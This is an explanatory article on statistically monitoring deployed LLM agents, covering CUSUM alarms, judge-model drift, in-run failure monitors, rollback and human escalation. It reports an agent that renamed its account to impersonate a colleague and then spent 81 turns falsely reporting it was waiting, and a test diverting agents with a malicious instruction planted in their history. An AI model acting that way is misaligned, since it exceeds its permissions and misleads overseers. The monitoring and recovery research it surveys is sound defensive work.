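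On the logarithmic scale, the threshold is ln(100) = 4.61. If monitoring starts when the policy changes, the sum takes about 4.61 / 0.0207 = 223 audited replies to reach it, or four to five days. This is a rough average, because the sum usually overshoots the threshold slightly and chance can make detection faster or slower.

### CUSUM and the cost of a long healthy period

A plain e-process responds slowly if the agent has worked well for a long time. In 30 healthy days, the auditor reads 1,500 drafts and the sum falls to about −25. After the policy changes, it has to climb back to zero before it can approach 4.61, which takes about 1,440 replies, or 29 days.

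*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, avoids this by never letting the sum fall below zero. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. After each reply, the shop updates the sum W:

W(new) = max(0, W(old) + ln(likelihood ratio))

It raises an alarm when W reaches the threshold. This is equivalent to starting a new e-process at every reply and watching whichever has the most evidence. With a threshold of 4.61, CUSUM still needs roughly 223 replies after the change, even if the agent has worked well for a year. (A later section applies the same method to the steps of a single run.)

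The drawback is that CUSUM gives a weaker guarantee. Because it keeps restarting, it will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. The threshold controls the *average run length*, which is the average number of replies before a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 result by Gary Lorden that guarantees an average of at least 1/α for detectors of this kind.

A threshold of ln(100) guarantees an average of at least 100 replies between false alarms, which is only two days of audits. The true average in this example is much longer, about 5,650 replies or nearly four months, according to a standard approximation that ignores overshoot. To guarantee an average of at least a year between false alarms (18,250 replies), the shop can raise the threshold to ln(18,250) = 9.81. Detection then takes about 475 replies, or nine to ten days.

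Operators can also set the threshold by simulation, but the result may be imprecise. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) calibrated two monitoring policies for an average run length of 200,000. On fresh simulated data, one averaged about 192,000 and the other only 154,000.

A plain e-process suits a question with a clear starting date, such as whether Monday's release is worse than the previous version. CUSUM is usually more practical for an agent that may run for years, especially if the first response to an alarm is easy to carry out. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several responses short of retraining, including further auditing, human review and suspending one feature. The shop might respond to a CUSUM alarm by auditing another 200 drafts that day.

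Both methods depend on the rates that the shop chooses. With 5% and 10%, the sum climbs on average only if the true defect rate is above 7.2%, so a lasting rise to 7% could go unnoticed for a long time. If the shop decides that anything up to 7% is tolerable, it should compare 10% with 7% instead. A defect then adds 0.357 and a good reply subtracts 0.033. This produces fewer alarms about small changes, but detecting a rise to 10% takes about 750 replies, or 15 days, which is three times as long as when the shop compares 10% with 5%.

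### Watching several quality dimensions

Suppose the auditor marks each draft for tone, compliance, citation and completeness as well as correctness. Five e-processes, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, could together have up to a 5% chance of at least one. The Bonferroni correction keeps the total at 1% by allowing each e-process a 0.2% chance. This raises each threshold from 100 to 500, or ln(500) = 6.21 on the logarithmic scale. If every dimension has the same rates as before, detecting a doubling of the defect rate takes about 301 replies, or six days, instead of 223 replies. The correction is valid even if defects in different dimensions tend to occur together.

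The shop can do slightly better by averaging the five e-processes and raising an alarm when the average reaches 100. The average is itself an e-process, and it must be at least 100 whenever one of the five reaches 500, so this alarm never comes later than the corrected one. However, an alarm on the average doesn't by itself show which dimension caused it.

Running five CUSUM charts requires a different kind of guarantee, because each chart will eventually raise a false alarm. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) proposes a family of error measures for this setting, called "error over patience". One of its procedures is a form of Bonferroni correction that applies the same threshold to every stream.

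Monitoring topics separately can also help. In Li's experiments, quality fell on one topic and one dimension, and a cheap judge model could not detect the fall. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the mild version of this fall, even when an expensive judge scored 30% of the items. A monitor for each topic did detect it. For the refund shop, adding topics would leave fewer marks for each monitor than adding dimensions would, because each audited draft is marked on all five dimensions but belongs to only one topic. If the shop split its 50 daily drafts evenly among five topics, it would have only ten a day for each.

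### A test for harmful shift

The refund calculation treats the 5% baseline as known. In practice, the shop estimated it from a sample. If it found 50 defects in 1,000 drafts at launch, the true rate could easily be a percentage point higher or lower. It also had to guess that the new rate would be 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test deals with both problems:

1. The operator chooses a measure of error with a fixed range, such as 0 for a good reply and 1 for a defect, and a tolerance.
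2. From the launch sample, the operator calculates an upper bound, U, on the original error rate.
3. After each new checked answer or batch of answers, the operator calculates a lower bound, L, on the average error rate since monitoring began. With high probability, this bound holds at every point in time simultaneously.
4. The operator raises an alarm when L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

If U has a 1% chance of being wrong and L has a 4% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The test makes no assumption about the kind of shift, and the answers can arrive late.

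Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on images as well as simulated data. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits, distorted new digits, and tested whether its error rate had risen by more than 10 percentage points. Some distortions were harmless, and the test raised no alarm for them. Moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it is perhaps the mildest distortion to a person's eye. In a second experiment, with a different kind of classifier, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently raised an alarm. As with the user prompts in the previous section, the size of the change was a poor predictor of the harm.

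One drawback is that the test tracks the average defect rate since monitoring began. Suppose the refund agent's defect rate is 5% for the first 30 days, then rises to 10%, and the shop tolerates up to 7%. The average takes another 20 days to reach 7%, so the test could not be expected to raise an alarm sooner, even if the auditor read every draft.

### Repeated shifts and changing models

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current error rate instead of the long-run average. They allow the data to shift in any way and any number of times. If z is the error on one answer and ε is the highest acceptable error rate, each answer multiplies the evidence by:

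1 + λ(z − ε)

Here λ is the size of the bet. Setting ε = 0.05 and λ = 1.053 gives the refund shop's multipliers of 2 and 0.947. Timans and colleagues recalculate λ from past errors instead of fixing it in advance, so the operator doesn't have to guess the new error rate. The bet drops to zero while the observed error rate is below the limit, which avoids much of the loss from a fixed bet in a healthy period.

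The betting test still bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but in the worst case, the later the shift comes, the longer the test takes to detect it. Using only recent answers to set the bet makes the test respond faster, but it also makes false alarms more likely if those answers happen to be misleading. In one experiment, the share of irrelevant images mixed into a classifier's input grew in steps of 5 percentage points. The betting test followed the true error rate more closely than the other methods with a false-alarm guarantee. A plain running average reacted quickly but raised many false alarms.

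The model may also change during monitoring. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers that update themselves on each new batch of unlabelled images. Its test compares the average error of the whole sequence of models with the error of the original model. By the same principle, the refund shop could retrain its agent every month and still keep its launch baseline, attributing each draft's errors to the version that wrote it.

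Schirmer and colleagues also developed a version that needs no new labels. It estimates how often the model is wrong from the model's own uncertainty. When they added severe noise to the images, this version raised an alarm within 25 steps. It also detected a model that had updated itself so aggressively that it gave every image the same label.

The guarantee for this version depends on an assumption about how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones as the data shift. The assumption held in most of Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, but an operator needs labels to check it. It looks unsafe for the refund agent, which would be just as confident about the old 30-day policy after the rules had changed. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that detection may be too slow where late alarms do more harm than false ones. They suggest controlling the average run length there instead,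 as CUSUM does.

### Stretching a small audit with a judge model

A judge model can score all 1,000 drafts for much less than a person would cost, but it makes mistakes. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the audit sample to correct them:

estimated defect rate = judge's rate on the unaudited drafts + (auditor's rate − judge's rate) on the audited drafts

Suppose the judge flags 8% of the unaudited drafts. In the audit sample, the judge flags 6% and the auditor flags 10%. The estimate is 8% + (10% − 6%) = 12%. If the auditor is right and the shop picks the sample at random, the estimate is correct on average, no matter how biased the judge is.

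How much the judge helps depends on how often it disagrees with the auditor. If the true defect rate is 10%, an estimate from 50 audited drafts alone has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. Adding a judge that disagrees with the auditor on 5% of drafts, equally in both directions, reduces this to 3.3 points, about the same as auditing 83 drafts without the judge. But when defects are rare, even a judge that is right 90% of the time can make the estimate less precise. If it disagrees with the auditor on 10% of drafts, the standard error rises to 4.6 points, and the shop would do better without it.

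Multiplying both of the judge's rates by a weight solves this. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge out. For the judge that disagrees on 10% of drafts, a weight of about 0.4 lowers the standard error to 3.8 points.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines this estimate with Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. The method sets the weight using only earlier data, which preserves the false-alarm guarantee. The guarantee holds no matter how bad the judge is, but a bad judge brings little benefit.

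The researchers tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, that answered questions from medical, general-knowledge and commonsense benchmarks. At each step, the monitor received one question with a known answer and 15 without. A second language model also answered the questions, and its answers stood in for the missing correct answers. From step 200, the researchers switched to harder questions. The average error since the start passed the permitted limit at step 280. The prediction-powered test, which also used the second model's answers, raised an alarm at around step 500. A test that used only the known answers raised one at around step 530.

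That gain is modest, but it grew with better labelling models:

| Labelling model | Average alarm step, weight fixed at 1 | Average alarm step, adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With GPT-4.1 and an adaptive weight, the alarm came about 170 steps after the error passed the limit, compared with 250 when using known answers alone. The weakest model gave almost no benefit at a fixed weight of 1. Current models are much stronger than any in the table, so they might do better on questions like these. But benchmark questions have one right answer, and judges may disagree with people more often about tone or the handling of a complaint. The experiment also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many operators would find too high, and lowering it would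 delay every alarm.

Tenzer and colleagues propose an alternative for cases where the judge is inaccurate or there are few unaudited answers. Their test bets directly on predictions for the unaudited answers, and in some experiments it detected changes faster than prediction-powered inference. But it needs an extra assumption. One version of the test assumes that the judge's pattern of errors stays fixed, so any change in its scores must come from a change in quality. Updating the judge would break that assumption.

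A shop can also save audit time by checking more answers when requests change and fewer when they do not. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* tested a policy of this kind, but after a harmless shift the policy kept auditing almost every answer. A modified policy accepted the new mix of requests as normal once audits had shown that errors remained below the limit. It eventually audited less than 1% of answers and raised the same alarms for harmful shifts in the cases tested.

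### When the judge itself drifts

Even if a judge model stays the same, it can agree less with people over time because users, policies or the mix of cases have changed. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift". The refund shop's judge would have this problem if its instructions still contained the 30-day policy. It would approve the 50 newly wrong drafts a day, and the defect rate it measured would stay at 5%.

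Prediction-powered monitoring can account for this if the auditor knows the new policy. The gap between the auditor's rate and the judge's would rise from zero to 5 percentage points, and the estimate would rise with it. But all the evidence would come from the 50 audited drafts, so the judge would not speed up detection. A shop that measured the judge's error only at launch and kept using that correction would miss the decline.

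Many companies skip the regular human audit and treat a strong judge's scores as the truth. A fall in the scores could mean that the agent has got worse or that the judge has become stricter. Li's method distinguishes these cases using *anchors*, a fixed set of old outputs that people have already scored. The current judge rescores one anchor at regular intervals, and an e-process tracks the gap between its scores and the human ones. Changes in the agent cannot affect the anchors, so a change in the gap suggests that the judge has changed. A second e-process monitors the agent's new outputs. If the anchor e-process raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the second one does, the method attributes the change to the judge.

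Li tested this on 60 simulated streams of 1,200 chatbot responses, with 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five responses. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, scores rose on most dimensions by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the switch in all 60 streams, typically after about 500 responses. When the outputs were summaries, it detected the switch in 50 of 60 streams.

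A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because lower scores made the agent appear worse. The method wrongly blamed the agent in 29 of 120 streams when it waited 50 items for an anchor alarm, and in 10 of 120 when it waited 300. It was unreliable with too few anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 responses, it blamed the agent for 48 of 60 simulated changes that affected only the judge.

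If both the agent and the judge have changed, the method attributes the change to the judge, since the judge's scores are no longer reliable evidence about the agent. The shop then has to check the agent separately. If the judge has become more lenient, its higher scores can also hide a real fall in quality.

Once the shop knows that the judge has changed, it might try to correct the new scores by adding or subtracting a constant. This doesn't always work, as Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found when they compared old and new versions of three open models as judges of machine-learning research proposals:

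| Change of judge | Main effect | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Scores were more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations | Recalibrate the scores |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | The new judge was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals got the same score | Don't use the new judge |

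The new Mistral judge still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so someone who read a few of its reviews might not have noticed the problem. It also worked normally on code, which suggests that a shop should test a judge on the kind of task it will score. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 trial judgements on examples of known quality before a new judge scores anything important. They set the thresholds after seeing most of their data, but applied them unchanged to a switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The check indicated that the new judge was stricter and needed recalibration, and a larger test confirmed that it was stricter.

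Like the shop's old test questions, anchors go out of date when the refund policy changes. A judge that correctly applies the new policy will disagree with the old human scores, and Li's method will wrongly detect drift in the judge. Li recommends rescoring the anchors periodically. The shop should also rescore them whenever it changes a policy.

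## Detecting and repairing failures within a single run

Auditing a sample of drafts can show within days that an agent has got worse, but it cannot help a customer whose refund is going wrong now. To help that customer, the operator has to notice the failing run while it is in progress, then repair or stop it. The refund agent might query the same order repeatedly, lose track of what the customer asked for, or add up two prices wrongly. Several of the researchers below also call such failures "drift".

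A second language model could judge every step the agent takes, but this can cost more than running the agent. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tests two cheaper methods. A statistical monitor checks the logs for unusual behaviour, and a set of simple programs recomputes parts of the agent's work. Dubey then uses the programs to trigger repairs.

### What the monitor reads at each step

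After each step, Dubey's basic monitor turns the log into 43 numbers, in three groups called channels:

- The text channel has 32 numbers that summarise the step's text, including any tool results. The software computes them from overlapping three-character sequences, so it needs no embedding model.
- The uncertainty channel has four numbers, which reflect how probable the model considered the tokens it produced.
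- The action channel has seven numbers, which cover the type of action, the time it took, the length of the output and any error.

Dubey also tested the monitor without the uncertainty channel on four datasets and found no loss of accuracy. An operator can therefore use this version with a provider that withholds token probabilities, as long as the logs include structured tool results. Preparing and scoring the numbers typically takes less than a millisecond per step.

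### From surprise to an alarm

The monitor learns only from healthy runs. It predicts the next step's numbers from those of the steps so far. As the predictor, Dubey uses an *echo-state network*, which passes each step's numbers through a fixed network of random connections that retains some information about earlier steps. Only the final layer has to be fitted, using a form of linear regression. Fitting takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a GRU, a common type of trained recurrent network.

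During a live run, the monitor compares each number with its forecast, divides the gap by the typical gap in healthy runs, and squares the result. The largest of these values in a channel is that channel's *surprise*. Dubey averages it over several networks. For example, if the forecast is 200 words and the typical gap is 50, an output of 350 words is off by 3 times the typical gap. Squaring that gives 9, which is the channel's surprise if no other value is larger.

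A single odd step may be harmless, so the monitor adds up the surprise with CUSUM, the running sum that the refund shop used for its audits:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + z − κ)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the surprise exceeds its healthy average, and κ is an allowance subtracted from z so that the sum falls during ordinary steps. If healthy surprise averages 4 with a standard deviation of 2, a surprise of 9 gives z = 2.5. With κ = 0.5, that step adds 2 to the sum, and three such steps in a row add 6.

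The monitor keeps a separate sum for each channel and raises an alarm when the highest sum crosses a threshold. If it averaged all 43 numbers instead, a change in the four uncertainty numbers would barely affect the average. In Dubey's simulations, using the highest sum mattered more than the choice of predictor, and a GRU with the same alarm rule outperformed the echo-state network.

To set the threshold, the operator runs the monitor on a separate set of healthy runs and records each run's highest sum. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the level that only 5% of those runs exceed. Using the highest sum accounts for the monitor checking at every step. The 5% rate holds only if later healthy runs resemble these.

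### Which failures the monitor catches

Dubey assembled 2,823 runs from three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and injected faults into many of them at known steps. The breakdown by type of failure covers nine datasets of agents at work, not the whole collection:

| Failure | What happens | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Looping | The agent repeats itself | 48% to 100% |
| Tool cascade | Tool errors pile up | 17% to 100% |
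| Change of goal | The agent pursues a different task | 66% to 86% on four of the five datasets that include it |
| Malformed result | A tool returns garbled data | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document | A search returns an irrelevant text | 0% to 20% |

The monitor detects changes in behaviour well, but an agent that reads the wrong document and carries on as usual looks healthy. Dubey therefore added nine measures of content, such as how closely a tool's result matches the query. In a pooled comparison, these measures raised detection of content faults from 27% to 58%. No version of the monitor can detect a plausible wrong number. If the database returns a price of $54 instead of $45, the rest of the log may look normal.

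The monitor also needs time to accumulate evidence. When a run continued for at least nine steps after the fault, the echo-state network detected 40 percentage points more failures than a simpler monitor without memory. When the run ended within three steps, its lead was only 9 points. On AFTraj-2K, a dataset from another research group, 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of the first error, and the monitor caught just 4.8% of failures at a 5% false-alarm setting. A refund run of five or six steps would give it little time to detect a failure.

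### Why each agent needs its own calibration

Healthy behaviour differs between models. Dubey fitted the monitor on runs by Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools. The monitor's AUROC (the same measure as the AUC used earlier for model-change tests) was 0.527, barely better than guessing, and it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on Llama's own healthy runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885, which shows that the failures were detectable with the right baseline.

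The model's temperature setting also affects how well the monitor works. In one set of high-temperature runs, the monitor raised false alarms on 36% of the healthy ones, even though Dubey had fitted it at the same temperature.

A sudden rise in alarms may therefore mean that more runs are failing, or that the provider has changed the model in a way that makes healthy runs look strange. The fixed-prompt tests described earlier can help an operator tell which. If the model has changed, the operator needs to collect new healthy runs and refit the monitor.

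### Checks that recompute the work

Some mistakes break a rule that a program can test directly. Dubey wrote three such checks:

- The totals check recomputes the agent's stated total from the tool results in that run.
- The required-calls check confirms that the agent made every tool call the task needs.
- The tool-result check confirms that each result has a form the tool can return.

Suppose a customer returns a $40 jacket and is also owed $5 for postage, but the refund agent promises $54. The totals check adds the two amounts from the database and finds the error. If the agent had guessed the correct total of $45 without looking up the order, the required-calls check would catch the missing lookup. Neither check requires healthy runs, an alarm threshold or an answer key.

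Dubey compared them with the statistical monitor on the same runs:

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms on healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Totals check | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Totals and required-calls checks | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

The totals check alone caught only slightly more failures than the monitor, so its main advantage is the lack of false alarms. The monitor measures how unusual a run is, which is only loosely related to whether its answer is right. A customer with three overlapping orders may need an unusual number of lookups and still get the correct refund. An agent can also add two prices wrongly in a run that otherwise looks ordinary. The totals check instead tests a condition that every correct answer must satisfy.

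Dubey had studied the failures in these runs before writing the checks, which gave the checks an unfair advantage. On 120 later runs, the totals check, unchanged, caught 54% of failures, and adding the required-calls check raised this to 93%. There were again no false alarms in 64 healthy runs, though with both sets combined, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%. Without adjustment, the checks also caught all 110 failures on Llama 3.1 8B and raised no alarms on the 10 healthy runs.

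The tool-result check raised no alarms in 1,825 healthy runs. It caught 46% of the runs in which Dubey had corrupted the data in the agent's context, nearly always within one step.

These results depend on the tasks, which had totals to add up and a known list of required calls. A totals check cannot detect an insincere apology. It would also approve a refund made under the shop's old 30-day policy if the sum was right. But simple checks can still catch many failures. In 30 runs without injected faults, Dubey found 11 failures, seven of which had stopped without giving an answer. A five-line program that looks for an empty or unfinished last step caught all seven. An operator could reasonably start with checks like these and add a statistical monitor for long runs, where there is more behaviour to observe and rules are harder to write in advance.

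### Rolling back and running again

When a check flags a run, Dubey's system returns to a *checkpoint*, the last step at which the agent gathered facts. It rebuilds the conversation up to that point and has the model continue from there. Some new attempts succeed by luck, because the model's output varies, so Dubey also measured how often a fresh attempt succeeded without any hint. The comparison used 55 failed runs, with three repeats for each method:

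| Hint after the rollback | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| A general instruction to check the work | 36% |
| The check's full finding, with values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Naming the failed check was the only approach that was clearly better than a fresh attempt once Dubey corrected for the number of comparisons. The full findings worked no better, even though they contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases, so the agent's success did not come from copying the answer. With so few runs, though, the gap between 45% and 36% could be due to chance.

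Telling the agent which check had failed raised task success from 52% to 73% across all 120 runs, including those that were correct on the first attempt. It recovered 25 failed runs and used about one extra model call per run. It broke no correct runs because the checks had flagged none of them. The statistical monitor's false alarms would have sent some correct answers back for another attempt, which could have made them worse.

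Retrying helps only if the cause of the failure is gone the second time. In 25 live runs with injected faults, retrying fixed four of the five failures caused by a change of goal, and none of the others. When a tool was broken, retrying produced the same broken result. The system could still save time by stopping looping runs after 10 steps instead of 30.

The rollback also has to go back far enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through the run, long before it became visible. The researchers judged that restoring the agents' earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored run would probably have repeated it.

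In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. A reviewer that reads what the agent has ignored might therefore catch many failures. These figures are tentative, since a language model did the annotation and nobody re-ran the tasks to test the proposed remedies.

### What the agent should remember

An agent that forgets its failed attempt may make the same mistake again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that restores both the conversation and the environment to an earlier checkpoint but keeps separate notes. A model reviews the run periodically, and more often when trouble seems likely. If the run is failing, the model picks the latest checkpoint where the obstacle is absent, to preserve as much good work as possible.

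The notes record what the agent has learned but leave out claims about the current state, which may no longer be true after a rollback. For example, the notes could include "the blue key opens the cupboard" but not "I am holding the blue key."

The researchers tested the parts separately on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, with the model DeepSeek-V3:

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
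| No recovery method | 67.9% |
| Rollback without notes | 69.4% |
| Notes without rollback | 70.5% |
| Rollback with notes | 76.8% |

Neither the notes nor the rollback helped much by itself. After a rollback without notes, the agent could repeat its mistake, and if it had only the notes, it had to work around the damage.

### Stability scores and companions

Other researchers have proposed broader measures of whether an agent is going off course. The *Agent Stability Index*, which Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, introduces, combines 12 measures, each scaled so that 1 means perfectly stable:

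| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs, reasoning steps, calibration of confidence |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools, order of calls, parameters |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Agreement, efficiency of handoffs, adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Output length, new kinds of error, human interventions |

The index averages the three measures in each group and adds up the weighted results. It compares later windows of 50 interactions with a baseline from the first 20. An alarm requires a score below 0.75 in three windows in a row.

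Rath's drift rates and mitigation gains all come from a simulation of 847 workflows, in which task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. Summarising old history, routing work away from unstable agents, and adding examples of early good behaviour to the prompt together lowered the drift index by 81.5% (0.05 instead of 0.27). This is not an 81.5% reduction in errors. One passage describes the data as coming from financial-services applications, but the methods section describes only simulated workflows. The numbers therefore depend on Rath's assumptions about how agents behave and are not reliable forecasts for operators.

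The simulated decline also speeds up over time, which may not happen in real agents. *Drift No More?* (2025) models divergence over a conversation as a bounded process, with forces that pull the agent back towards its goal.

Even as a measure, the index can hide a failure in one of its 12 component measures, a weakness that Dubey's per-channel rule avoids. If an agent's choice of tools went from perfectly stable to completely unstable and nothing else changed, the index would fall only from 1 to 0.92. At least three of the component measures would have to collapse before a perfect score could drop below 0.75. The index's long windows also make it unsuitable for a six-step refund run and better suited to agents that work together over hundreds of interactions.

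The *Intent Drift Score*, from *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, tracks a single conversation as it unfolds by combining signals about meaning, structure and timing. Its correlation with human ratings was above 0.82, which is encouraging, but a correlation doesn't provide an alarm threshold or a false-alarm rate. The score is also monotone (it moves in only one direction as the conversation grows), so an agent that strayed and then returned to its task would presumably keep its bad score, whereas a CUSUM can fall back to zero.

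*The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) uses a language model to monitor an agent during a run. Every two steps, the model classifies the agent as on track, looping, drifting or stuck, and adds guidance to its context if necessary. The agent then continues without a rollback. In early tests on a logical paradox, this cut repetition by 52% to 62% and took about 11% of the running time. But across six kinds of task, the average effect on repetition was close to zero. The agent did worse with the companion on one structured task, choosing a database, and two very small models did not benefit from it.

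Khan and Khan also built a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations while it generates text and adds no measurable delay. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.840, but on only 35 examples, which the companion had labelled. Khan and Khan call their work a feasibility study. *Goal-Drift Probes* reports a stronger result for Qwen2.5 7B on simulated household tasks, where probes predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUC of 0.989. Companies that rent their model usually cannot use probes.

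### Why resetting the conversation does not undo actions

A rollback is simple when an agent has only read things. Once it has sent an email or changed a record, a rollback has to undo those effects as well as restore the agent's context, and deleting messages from the conversation only restores the context.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" instead of searching for Turner. It then sent its question to somebody else and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Resetting the conversation would have erased the agent's record of the new name but left the account renamed.

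A reset can also cause new damage. Suppose the shop lets its agent pay refunds directly. The agent pays a $45 refund at step 6, makes a mistake at step 8, and is reset to step 5. The payment is no longer in its conversation, so it may pay again. Wang and colleagues warn that agents restored by current frameworks can repeat payments this way.

Payment systems often block duplicates with an *idempotency key*, a label that stays the same when a program repeats a request. This can fail with an agent, because the model rewrites the request each time and may word it differently. If the key comes from the wording, a reworded request gets a new key, and the payment can go through twice. The shop could instead derive the key from the order and item numbers, and keep a list of completed payments outside the conversation.

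*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters to restore both the conversation and the agent's working files. Its system saves the two together. On 82 software tasks, it raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Restoring the conversation but not the files lowered success to 43.9%, which was worse than having no rollback. Each time the agents in this test submitted their work, a program reported the first unmet requirement, an advantage that most deployed agents lack.

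AgentRewind restores only files, so it cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. For some of these, an agent can take a *compensating action*, such as cancelling a courier it has booked. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that do this. SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step in advance and carries them out in reverse order after a failure, while STRATUS keeps a stack of past actions for a separate "undo agent" to reverse. There is little evidence on how well such methods work in practice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any form of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after data had become corrupted, or what resources it used.

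Undoing an action can also destroy somebody else's work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, had an agent edit a file, edited a different paragraph themselves, and then restored the file's original contents. This erased the second edit in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the changes removed the agent's edit and kept the second. When both edits affected the same line, the method stopped and left the decision to a person.

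### Finding out what a failed run has changed

Before choosing a repair, the operator needs to know what the agent did after it went wrong. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, trained a small language model to investigate this. It works separately from the main agent and has five jobs:

1. Decide whether a given step fits the original task.
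2. If it does not, list the changes that the step made to outside systems.
3. Identify the applications involved, so that the system can fetch their documentation.
4. Use the documentation to sort the changes into reversible and irreversible ones.
5. Recommend a rollback or send the case to a person with a report.

The investigation starts at the step where a separate detector estimates that the trouble began. It moves backwards until it finds several good steps in a row, since one good step could be a coincidence. Because it never moves forwards, it could miss a payment made after its starting step. An operator could avoid this by starting from the last step of the run.

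The researchers tested the system on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and music. They diverted the agent by inserting a malicious instruction into its history. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 35.3% to zero, and the recovery system, using a model with 2 billion parameters, brought it back to 27.5%. In a second test, the instruction stayed in the environment, where the agent could read it again after the rollback, so the recovery system also had to warn the agent. GPT-4o then reached 35.0%, compared with 42.5% without the attack. The weaker GPT-4o mini often failed to use the warning and reached 7.5%, compared with 20.0% without the attack.

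These tests covered only diversions that the system could fix by rolling back the conversation. The system does not yet reverse changes itself, and the researchers did not test a full recovery after the agent had altered something. When they trained their better model, it improved least at sorting changes into reversible and irreversible ones.

### When a run has to go to a person

A person should take over when an automatic repair could make things worse or has no realistic chance of working. The clearest case is a harmful action that the agent cannot undo. El Hamraoui and colleagues define a change as irreversible if the agent cannot restore the earlier state with the operations and information available at the time of recovery. They argue that a single irreversible change makes fully automatic recovery unsafe. Their current system is stricter and is designed to call a person after any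 off-task change.

By then the harm has already happened, so the operator also needs a rule for stopping the agent beforehand. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes. The examples below apply their classes to the refund shop:

| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Looking up an order | Act alone |
| Restorable | Editing a private draft with a saved copy | Act, then notify |
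| Compensable | Booking a courier that the shop can cancel for $5 | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Paying a refund that only the customer can return | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Emailing a customer's details to a stranger | Never act alone |

An action counts as restorable only if the system has a complete record of the earlier state, the agent has the authority to restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. For example, a shop can delete its copy of an email it sent, but the recipient may already have read it.

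A tool's name doesn't reliably indicate its class. Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in an ordinary text box. Reopening the tab recovered the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Sufi also reviewed 148 tools with AI assistance and agreed with the draft classification for only 75. The shop should therefore test whether it can undo each action before letting the agent take it alone.

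Staff who are asked for approval too often might start giving it without reading the requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs to see when a guard based on their classes would have required human approval. It would have done so 1,904 times in 1,209 ordinary runs, or about 1.6 times per run. At that rate, a shop with 1,000 runs a day would need nearly 1,600 approvals. The shop could reduce the number by making more actions reversible, for instance by holding each refund for an hour before sending the money.

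Some runs should go to a person even if they have done no harm. Dubey's system escalates failures caused by a broken tool instead of retrying. Repeated failure is another reason to stop. Yu and colleagues set a maximum number of rollbacks per run, and Zhuang and colleagues ended a run when it failed the same requirement five times in a row.

At the refund shop, the agent should retry automatically when an unsent draft has the wrong total, but a person should handle a payment to the wrong customer. That person needs more than the last few messages. The report in El Hamraoui and colleagues' system gives the original goal, the step where the run went wrong, the changes the agent made, the remaining risk and a recommended next action.

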